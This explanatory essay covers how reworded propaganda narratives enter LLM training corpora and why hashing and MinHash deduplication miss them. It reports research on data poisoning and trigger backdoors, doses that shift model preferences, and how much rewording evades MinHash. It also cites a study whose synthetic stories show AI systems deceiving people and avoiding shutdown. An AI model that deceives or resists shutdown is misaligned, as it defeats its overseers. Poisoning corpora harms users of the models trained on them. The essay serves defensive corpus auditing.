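# Detecting the same narrative, reworded, across many web documents

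## What a repeated narrative is and how it enters a training corpus

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from a training corpus, a collection of trillions of words of text that comes largely from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to put something into the corpus. A seeder is a person or group that publishes text to influence models later trained on it, and the obvious tactic is to publish one story many times. Corpus builders counter this by removing duplicate pages, but that fails when every copy uses different words. A seeder with a language model can now produce ten thousand versions of a story for very little money.

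Finding pages that contain the same narrative in different words is a partly solved technical problem. It is much harder to decide whether the pages were written by a few coordinated authors or by thousands of people who happen to agree. A corpus builder who mistakes widespread agreement for coordination removes a common opinion along with the propaganda.

### Topic, stance, claim and narrative

Take an invented chatbot, Orvane, and an invented accusation against it. Five short texts show the distinctions that a detector has to make.

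| Name | Text | Stance towards the accusation | Words shared with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | The chatbot Orvane passes its users' messages to insurance companies. | supports | all 10 |
| Paraphrase | Whatever you type into Orvane ends up with the firms that insure you. | supports | 2 |
| Translation | Der Chatbot Orvane gibt die Nachrichten seiner Nutzer an Versicherungen weiter. | supports | 2 |
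| Denial | The chatbot Orvane does not pass its users' messages to insurance companies. | opposes | 9 |
| Privacy tip | Check how long a chatbot company keeps your messages before you type anything private. | neutral | 2 |

A text's topic is what it is about, regardless of what it asserts. All five texts have the same topic, which is what happens to the things people tell chatbots. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, whatever words express it. Only the seed, the paraphrase and the translation make the same claim. Stance is whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a claim or a subject.

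The word counts in the last column show why detection is difficult. The denial shares most of the seed's wording, which makes it a near-duplicate, but it means the opposite. The paraphrase and the translation are semantic duplicates, texts with the same meaning in different words or another language, but they share no more words with the seed than the harmless privacy tip does.

A seeder would usually surround an accusation with related claims, such as that insurers raise the premiums of users who mention symptoms, or that Orvane's owners hid the contract. Together they form a narrative, a small set of linked claims that tell one story or support one conclusion. The claims don't all have to appear on one page. One page might describe a customer whose premium doubled and another might claim to reveal the contract, and a reader who sees both can piece together the rest.

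People who have never heard of one another claim that "AI will cost many people their jobs" in newspaper columns, union newsletters and forum posts, without anyone organising them. To a program that sees only text, these pages look much like a successful Orvane campaign, with thousands of documents making one claim in varied words. The difference is in how the pages came to exist. If a few coordinated authors wrote all the Orvane pages while posing as many people, their agreement is manufactured consensus. The jobs pages reflect an opinion that people hold, and a model that is supposed to know what people think should learn it.

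### Measuring likeness of meaning

Counting shared words will not find a paraphrase that uses different words, so a program needs a way to represent meaning. It usually uses an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. For lists *a* and *b* it is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated texts. Clustering then groups texts whose embeddings are close together. Each cluster is a set of documents, passages or claims that the method treats as saying the same thing.

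Precision and recall measure the method's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pages in a corpus make the Orvane claim, and a detector returns 800 pages, of which 600 make it. Its precision, the share of returned pages that are correct, is 75%. Its recall, the share of the true pages that it found, is 60%. Low precision means the detector has wrongly returned pages such as denials and privacy tips, while low recall means seeded copies remain in the training data. To score a whole set of clusters, researchers often report the adjusted Rand index. For every pair of documents, it checks whether the predicted and true clusters agree on keeping the pair together or apart, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1 and random grouping scores about 0.

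### How a web page becomes training text

Most open web corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl each month. Each crawl has roughly 2 billion pieces of content, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates influence operations. Whether a site's articles enter the archive depends partly on how the site is built, because the crawler fetches raw HTML and does not run scripts. DFRLab spot-checked pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media under other names, and found that the archived copies lacked the articles because those sites load them by script. The Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, offers crawlers a sitemap that lists its pages, and the crawler has collected many of them.

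*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every processing step after the crawl. The developers took 104 crawls, ending in December 2024, and extracted the text from the page code. They then filtered 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist removed spam and adult sites, simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or internally repetitive, and a language classifier removed pages that were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents.

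None of these filters checks what a page asserts, so a fluent, properly punctuated page about Orvane passes them all. The language filter removes the German translation, but that page can still enter a multilingual corpus. *FineWeb2* (2025), for example, started from the roughly 60% of Common Crawl documents that an earlier corpus's English filter had rejected.

A few developers filter for content. The report on one multilingual model, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), describes steps against Russian state propaganda, including filtering by topic. It argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on certain subjects, so Russian-language pages about them present one side without reflecting organic agreement. This is a serious argument about manufactured consensus, but filtering by topic is an imprecise way to act on it. A topic filter aimed at the Orvane campaign would remove the denial and the privacy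 tip along with the seed.

Duplicate removal comes next. *Olmo 3* describes three stages, all of which compare wording. Removing exact copies cut the pool from about 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. MinHash, which estimates what fraction of short word or character sequences two documents share, then cut it to 9.8 billion by catching near-copies, such as the same article under different headers. The last stage searched within documents for repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more and removed 14% of the remaining text.

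Newer pipelines also start with exact hashing. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that exact hashing alone reduced 184.9 billion crawled documents to 41.4 billion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes using exact hashing, then MinHash, then edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. None of these methods removes the paraphrase.

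The final step is sampling, where developers decide how much of each kind of text to train the model on. For *Olmo 3* they sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then drew from the resulting 480 bins at different rates. In the report's example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. Sampling can therefore change a seeder's dose, which is the amount of text carrying a narrative that reaches training, counted in documents or as a share of tokens (the word fragments that models process). A thousand reworded Orvane pages that all landed in the top tier could enter training as seven thousand. Pages written by a chatbot may reach that tier easily, because the examples of good text used to train the quality classifier included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, which read roughly the same way.

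The same report cites earlier work in which pages with more copies tended to be of higher quality, which makes it harder to treat repetition as a warning sign. The researchers removed the copies anyway, but later reintroduced repetition for pages that their classifier rated highly.

### What assistants retrieve

Real campaigns are much larger than the Orvane example. CheckFirst, a Finland-based group of investigators, has tracked the Pravda network for years. Its *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles since June 2023 on 88 websites in 47 languages, with about 18,000 more each day. The network republishes Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in bulk and writes nothing of its own. Many copies within one language should therefore be easy to catch by their wording, but matching copies across languages is harder.

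Two studies from late 2026 examined how much of such material reaches people who ask AI assistants questions. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews around the Latvian parliamentary election of October 2026. Sources that a hostile state owns or influences appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% of the English answers and 4.0% of the Latvian ones.

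The category is broad. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an Estonian summary of the study, adds that the researchers put 54 questions to the assistants over ten weeks. It also reports that the shares fall to 17.8%, 6.6% and 1.4% when only state-owned sources count. The gap between languages remains under this stricter count. Despite its volume, the Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, far less than openly Russian institutions and media.

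The other study looked at data voids, subjects on which mainstream outlets publish little or nothing. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and almost nobody else covers. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers, and Mistral in 48%. Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed.

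Both studies measure what assistants retrieve from the web while answering, not what the models learned in training. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the language differences mainly to retrieval practices, partly because exposure did not rise before the election. Propastop also reports that Claude almost stopped using two Russian outlets shortly before the vote, which looks more like a changed search setting than a retrained model. The 34.6% figure is therefore not evidence of how much propaganda a training corpus contains.

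There is also a dispute about whether deliberate seeding causes chatbots to refer to Kremlin-linked sites. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found little evidence of deliberate manipulation and attributed the references to gaps in the available information. The Volnoye case fits that explanation well, but the Latvian results fit it less well because hostile sources there appeared most often on well-documented topics.

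### What corpus audits have found

Evidence about training has to come from the corpora. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These are still a tiny share of the archive, and a page in the archive may never be used to train a model. When DFRLab gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model completed it almost word for word. The archive held at least 17 copies of that article. The same test recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so something between the crawl and the finished model, perhaps Meta's filtering, affected which text the model could reproduce.

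State media's share of web pages varies widely by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for state media of every kind, from the BBC to RT. These outlets supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. In a small language, one government's publishing can therefore make up a large part of a model's training data. Li and colleagues also found that the 118 million articles they collected would shrink to 58 million if FineWeb's builders had used ordinary matching to remove duplicates across the whole corpus instead of within each crawl.

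Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long sequences of words that also appear in some 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Their further experiments link such text to more favourable answers about the Chinese government.

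Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. A blocklist of official sites would have missed most of the rest, because the text had already spread to other sites. Since Waight and colleagues matched long runs of identical words, the 1.64% excludes pages that tell the same stories in different words.

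## How repeated text, exact or reworded, changes a model

A detector with 60% recall leaves 400 of the 1,000 Orvane pages in the corpus. If a narrative's influence depends on its share of the training text, a bigger corpus dilutes the campaign, so a detector can miss many copies and still be good enough. If influence depends on the number of copies instead, a bigger corpus gives no protection, and the remaining 400 pages may influence a model nearly as much as all 1,000 would.

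### How much text moves a preference

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, ran the experiment closest to a seeding campaign. After finding that text in public comment sections can reach a training corpus, they tested its effect on training. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts that all favoured the same side, each for a different reason, such as safety, cost or comfort.

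The researchers mixed 40 of the 60 texts into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted name than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference scores about 50%.

At the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model scored 63.7%, which is 11.2 points higher than a clean model of the same size (52.5%). Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, cut the increase to 2.3 points. The table gives some of the other results, with token counts estimated from the training budget of about 40 tokens per parameter.

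| Model size | Share of tokens | Seeded tokens | Lift in base model | Lift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3B | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3B | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

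The effect levels off at high doses, so a detector that misses a small share of the seeded text can leave most of the effect in place. Removing 90% of the seeded text from the largest model's data, which would cut it from 0.1% of the data to 0.01%, would have lowered the base model's lift from 19.0 points to 18.7. Removing 99% would still have left a lift of 11.2 points.

The figures also suggest that the number of copies matters more than their share of the training data. The 709M model's share was a tenth of the 65M model's in the table's second row, but it received about the same number of seeded tokens and its lift was slightly larger. The number of seeded tokens predicts the results only roughly, since a 150M model moved 16.0 points on about 600,000 tokens, but share alone predicts them much less well.

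The difference affects how much text a detector has to find. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens, or about 100,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. The 520,000 tokens that the 1.3B model received would fill about 520 pages. Nobody has run this experiment at the scale of a current frontier model, so the amount needed to change one could be near either figure.

Only 40 short texts conveyed each preference, so even at the lowest dose, each text must have appeared well over a hundred times in the largest model's data. The result therefore reflects both varied wording and heavy exact repetition, which limits what can be concluded about rewording alone.

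### Why the fading after tuning matters

Most people use only tuned models, so a preference that disappears in tuning does them little harm. Tuning also removed more of the preference in larger models. At the highest dose, the 65M model kept about 40% of its lift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When Graf and colleagues removed the dialogue labels from their texts to make the texts look more like ordinary web text, the 1.3B base model still showed a lift of 18.2 points, which disappeared after tuning.

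If that pattern continues to frontier scale, a detector could miss many copies of a brand preference without much consequence, but the evidence is limited. The tuned 709M model's lift rose from 1.5 to 2.7 points and then fell to 0.9 as the dose increased a hundredfold, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. The study also used only one tuning recipe, and anyone can tune an open base model differently.

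A missing behaviour also doesn't prove that training has erased what produced it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on twenty invented facts, one after another. In 54 cases where the final model failed every question about a fact, it still kept a median of 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the fact's plain statement. Training on later facts had displaced these facts, which isn't the same as instruction tuning, but the result is a reason to doubt that a faded preference has gone.

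### A trigger needs less text than a belief

The best-known result on how many documents it takes to change a model concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Each poisoned document consisted of some normal text, the trigger and a run of gibberish.

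A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The models then produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The success of a different backdoor, which switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's output from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

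The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, slightly less text than the amount that moved Graf and colleagues' largest model by 11 points, yet they installed the backdoor reliably. A likely reason is that no other page in the corpus contains the trigger, so the model never learns a different continuation. By contrast, many pages compare Boeing with Airbus, and those that favour Airbus weaken the effect of text favouring Boeing. A model also has to express a belief however a user phrases the question, while it only has to produce a backdoor's behaviour in response to one string.

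Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. So 250 documents is not a threshold for narratives. Their results do show that a huge corpus does not protect a model by its size alone, at least where nothing else in the corpus contradicts the seeded text.

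Orvane falls between the two cases. Few pages contradict an accusation against an obscure chatbot, as with the claims about Volnoye that Mistral repeated. A seeder who picks a subject that nobody else covers may need an amount of text closer to that for a backdoor than to that for changing a preference between famous brands.

### What opposing text does

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied the opposition between true and false claims. They continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts that the models already knew. Some of the text stated the truth and the rest stated a plausible falsehood, for instance that hockey players hit a ball and not a puck. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic prose, so the wording of the falsehoods varied.

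When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it passed 55%. The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the effect of an even split. False answers replaced true ones, often abruptly after a long period of little change, while the share of unclear answers stayed fairly level. In Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave more unclear answers rather than the false one.

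This test was harsh because the extra training contained only these items. A 10% ratio there is far heavier exposure than 10% of the pages about hockey in a normal corpus. Comparing the ratios is still informative, because false items had little effect when most items were true, even when the models were trained on them repeatedly.

A detector can therefore do harm by removing the wrong pages. A filter that compares wording might remove the Orvane denial and keep the paraphrase. Fewer Orvane pages would then enter training, but a larger share of them would make the accusation.

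### Whether rewording teaches better than copying

If models learn a story better from varied wording than from exact copies, duplicate removal misses the more effective pages. Research on whether they do has produced conflicting results.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of those people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could recite the text but could hardly answer questions about it. A companion paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports 9.7% accuracy in this case and 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. The models trained on varied biographies attached each fact to the person's name, while those trained on a single biography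 spread it across the surrounding words.

However, varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography. Web training data already describes many subjects in varied wording, so a model trained on it might be able to use even an exact copy of the Orvane story more easily than the 9.7% suggests.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found less benefit. They resumed training a 7-billion-parameter model and inserted passages about fictional subjects ten times, 100 training steps apart, as either exact copies or paraphrases. Exact copies raised the probability of the right answer more at first, but the gain faded faster, and by the end the two were about equal.

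They also proposed a learnability threshold. If the interval between two encounters with a fact is too long, the model loses everything it gained from the first before the second, and never learns the fact. Frequency would then matter, and a bigger corpus would dilute a campaign after all. This threshold is hard to reconcile with the backdoor result, where 250 documents in 260 billion tokens were on average about a billion tokens apart. The lack of competing text around a trigger may explain the difference, but no experiment has settled the question.

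Differences in batch size, the number of sequences a model processes before each update, account for much of the disagreement over paraphrases. In a newer study, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size while training models on scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports the models had never seen. In small batches, exact copies stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did damage, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. In larger batches, the advantage of paraphrases shrank, apparently because the other text in each batch already prevents a model from overfitting to the copies. Allen-Zhu and Li had used a batch size of 96, and Chang and colleagues had used 2,048.

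Developers train large models with large batches, so plain paraphrasing probably does little to help these models learn, though retelling the material in a new genre does help some. Lee and colleagues rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page, then resumed a 7-billion-parameter model's original training with a batch size of 1,024. Every version of the experiment used the same number of tokens.

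| Training text | Accuracy on stated facts | Accuracy on inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| New genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

In the main experiments, the benefit of new genres grew with model size, up to 32 billion parameters. It did not depend on a strong model doing the rewriting, so a seeder could use a cheap one. The retellings also contained the tested phrases less often than the paraphrases did. The copies that models learned the most from therefore shared less wording with the source, and a word-matching detector is most likely to miss them.

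Corpus builders may produce such retellings by accident. Some now use a language model to rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the claims they planted survived this kind of rewriting.

The form of a text can matter as much as its wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained on facts written only as statements could not produce them when a prompt asked in list form. Writing 5% of the facts as requests raised success on other facts that appeared only as statements from zero to 38.1%, compared with 0.3% when more paraphrased statements were used instead. A seeder doesn't need to write such requests, because the web is already full of questions and answers on other subjects.

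In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, varied wording made a fact more usable at once but did not protect it from being overwritten. After training on twenty invented facts, their model answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones when every fact came with 24 varied examples, and 1% when every fact came as a repeated statement. This gap is not evidence that variety makes a fact last, because when they changed the training format separately for early and later facts, only the format of the later facts made a clear difference to how well the model remembered the earlier ones.

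A model can learn exact wording without seeing an exact copy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a test in which researchers took 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter model could complete word for word and removed every exact occurrence from the training data. A model trained on the remaining data could still complete over 60% of them, so deleting only exact matches may do little to prevent memorisation. Many of the sequences came from software licences, which exist in many slightly different versions, so the test is better evidence about near-duplicates than about free rewording.

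### When two wordings give the same training signal

For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters. Documents that produce similar gradients change the model in similar ways. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to study when different texts affect a model as repeats would.

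Researchers made altered versions of 1,000 educational web pages. Some versions were translations into Chinese, French or German, and others had dropped words, swapped characters or odd capital letters. For a range of models, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of each page and its altered version. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages, because the gradients mostly reflected language and spelling. In stronger models, translations were clearly closer to their originals by this measure.

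Kazdan and colleagues call two documents effective duplicates when the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least 1 − ε, for some small tolerance ε. The definition depends on the model, so a pair can be distinct for a small model and duplicates for a large one. They also derive an effective sample size, the number of independent documents that *n* partly redundant ones are worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)/*K*_eff)

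Here *K*_eff is the effective number of different meanings in the set. *ρ* (from 0 to 1) measures how much of the gradient comes from meaning instead of wording. For large *n*, the result levels off at *K*_eff/*ρ*.

Suppose all 1,000 Orvane pages have one meaning, so that *K*_eff is 1. They are then equivalent to about 48 independent documents if *ρ* is 0.02, and about 4 if *ρ* is 0.25. A low number means that most of the pages add little for a developer who wants variety, but it also means that the pages' updates reinforce one another, which helps the seeder. By the same formula, the average update at a *ρ* of 0.25 is about 16 times as large as the average update from 1,000 unrelated pages.

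The values of *ρ* in this example are invented, and the experiment did not include paraphrases. It is reasonable to expect paraphrases to behave like translations, since they keep the meaning and also stay in the same language, but this still has to be measured. In their own training runs, the researchers used exact repeats as a stand-in for semantic duplicates, because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates.

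Developers usually remove duplicates to improve a model's general quality, which can suffer greatly if they are left in. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used repeated documents for 10% of the training tokens. In the worst case, when each of those documents appeared roughly a hundred times, a 344-million-parameter model did only as well as one trained on clean data with two-thirds of the computing power. But 10% is ten thousand times the dose that moved Graf and colleagues' largest model by 11 points, so a developer who watches only overall quality is unlikely to notice a seeded narrative.

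### Stories about how AI behaves

Repeated text can also change how a model acts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. For each situation they generated thousands of documents in different forms, including news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. In one version of the documents the AI systems acted badly, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and in another they acted well. The documents made up about 1% of the training text, a thousand times the lowest share Graf and colleagues used.

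The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant. The model without added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. Stories of bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and stories of good behaviour cut it to 9%. On questions about situations the added documents did not cover, the stories of bad behaviour had no effect, while those of good behaviour still cut the rate from 40% to 6%.

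After tuning, the model trained on good stories kept its advantage. It chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary model, possibly because heavy exposure to the bad behaviour made it easier for tuning to target. But other ways of adding the bad stories caused lasting harm, so a developer can't count on this improvement.

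In the same study, a model trained without most discussion of AI chose badly 31% of the time, down from 45%. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed ordinary public writing about AI, including films, fiction and safety research, which no seeder had planted. Common opinion shifts a model through the same training process as propaganda does, so a developer cannot tell from a change in the model's behaviour which of the two caused it.

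## Why exact matching and MinHash miss reworded copies

A developer who can't recognise propaganda by its effect on a model has to look for it in the text before training. Corpus builders already run exact hashing and MinHash, but both compare only wording. The arithmetic behind MinHash shows how few words someone planting propaganda has to change to avoid a match.

### Exact hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. To remove exact copies, a program hashes every document and keeps only the first one with each hash. It never compares two documents directly, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the corpus.

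Developers often normalise text before hashing it so that trivial differences don't hide a copy. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, hashes normalised text with the standard function SHA-256. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) describes an older pipeline, CCNet, that lowercases text, strips special characters and hashes each line separately.

Tidying the text doesn't help exact matching once a word has changed. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, of 13,197 prompts people had typed to a chatbot, exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates and MinHash flagged 31.32%.

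### How MinHash works

MinHash estimates how much wording two documents share. According to Khan and colleagues, MinHash combined with a shortcut for choosing which documents to compare is by far the most popular way to remove duplicates from language-model data.

The program starts by cutting each document into short overlapping sequences, or shingles. With five-word shingles, the ten-word Orvane seed yields six, beginning with "The chatbot Orvane passes its" and "chatbot Orvane passes its users'". The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. For shingle sets *A* and *B*:

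*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Computing the score for every pair in a web corpus is infeasible, since ten billion documents make about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function assigns every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every shingle that occurs in either of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents' minimums match exactly when the shingle with the smallest number occurs in both, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity, *s*.

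One match gives little information about *s*, so the program repeats the procedure with many hash functions. A common choice is 112, which gives each document a signature of 112 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates *s*, with a standard error of about 0.04 when *s* is 0.8.

Two signatures are quick to compare, but there are still too many pairs to compare them all. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by dividing each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair only if their signatures match on every number in at least one band, and the program can find these pairs by looking up identical bands in a table.

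The chance that a pair becomes a candidate follows from *s*. One number matches with probability *s*, so a whole band matches with probability *s*^*r* and fails with probability 1 − *s*^*r*. All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance that at least one matches is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With 14 bands of 8 numbers, this gives:

| Jaccard similarity | Chance that the program compares the pair |
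|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.96% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.23 | 0.01% |

The curve rises steeply around (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which is about 0.72 here. Changing the number or size of the bands moves that point. Kocur (2026) used 8 bands of 8 hashes for *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of Polish text from before 1919, and this setting lowers the chance of catching a pair with 0.8 similarity to 77%.

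Most pipelines then check the candidates. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) used 14 bands of 8 to combine Arabic, Turkish and Hindi corpora. It kept only candidate pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8, joined linked pairs into clusters and retained one document from each. This procedure would reduce a thousand verbatim Orvane pages to one.

The choice of software matters much less than these settings. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a project on Armenian language models, ran two MinHash programs with 14 bands of 8 on 5.82 million documents. The program using five-word shingles flagged 22.4% of the documents, and the one using 30-character shingles flagged 23.5%. On a Russian collection from the same crawler, the five-word program removed only 0.9%. The developers attribute the gap to Armenian news sites, which repeat one another far more. Heavy duplication can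 therefore reflect a country's usual news practices, so it is weak evidence of a campaign.

### Two Orvane paraphrases by hand

Suppose a seeder lightly paraphrases the Orvane seed by changing "passes" to "hands", which gives "The chatbot Orvane hands its users' messages to insurance companies." Four of the seed's six shingles contain "passes", so the two sentences share only the other two. They have 10 distinct shingles between them, so their similarity is 2/10, or 0.2.

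With 112 hash functions, about 22 numbers would match. But the pair becomes a candidate only if all eight numbers in a band match. The chance of that is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000, for any one band, and about one in 28,000 for at least one of the 14 bands.

The free paraphrase from the first section, "Whatever you type into Orvane ends up with the firms that insure you", has no five-word shingle in common with the seed. Its similarity is 0, so the program will never compare the two, however many hash functions it uses. Shorter shingles help only with the light paraphrase:

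| Compared with the seed | Five-word shingles | Three-word shingles | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Denial | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Free paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Privacy tip | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

At every shingle length, the denial stays closer to the seed than the free paraphrase does.

Real pages are longer, so one changed word matters less, but changing the same proportion of words has a similar effect. If a rewriter replaces a fraction *p* of the words at random, a five-word shingle stays unchanged with probability *q* = (1 − *p*)⁵. The original and the rewritten page then have a similarity of about *q*/(2 − *q*).

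| Words changed | Jaccard similarity | Chance of comparison (14 bands of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 97% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.42 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.20 | 0.003% |

By this estimate, a page falls below a similarity of 0.8 once about one word in 43 has changed. The 2025 report *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* says MinHash catches "lightly paraphrased" text, which is fair only if "lightly" means a few changed words per hundred.

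Alrashed and Orabona use shingles of five characters. Changing a word breaks a smaller share of these than of five-word shingles, so a lightly edited copy has more in common with the original. But unrelated pages also share more character shingles, because ordinary words contain the same short sequences. A complete rewrite still removes most of the shingles a page shared with the original.

### A test on old newspapers

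To measure how many duplicates a method misses, researchers need a corpus whose duplicates are all known. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues built one for *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) from old American newspapers, which printed many news agency articles. Newspapers ran the same agency story within a day or so of one another, so annotators could find every copy by searching a single day's front pages.

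The resulting dataset, NEWS-COPY, has 27,210 articles from 973 newspapers, with 122,876 duplicate pairs. Two articles count as duplicates if they came from the same original article, no matter how much an editor had cut. On average, duplicates in the test set shared only 23% of their five-word shingles, and 19% of the pairs had no ten-word sequence in common. At a similarity of 0.23, MinHash with the standard 14 bands of 8 would compare about one pair in 9,000. Similarity varies between pairs, so MinHash would still find the closer ones.

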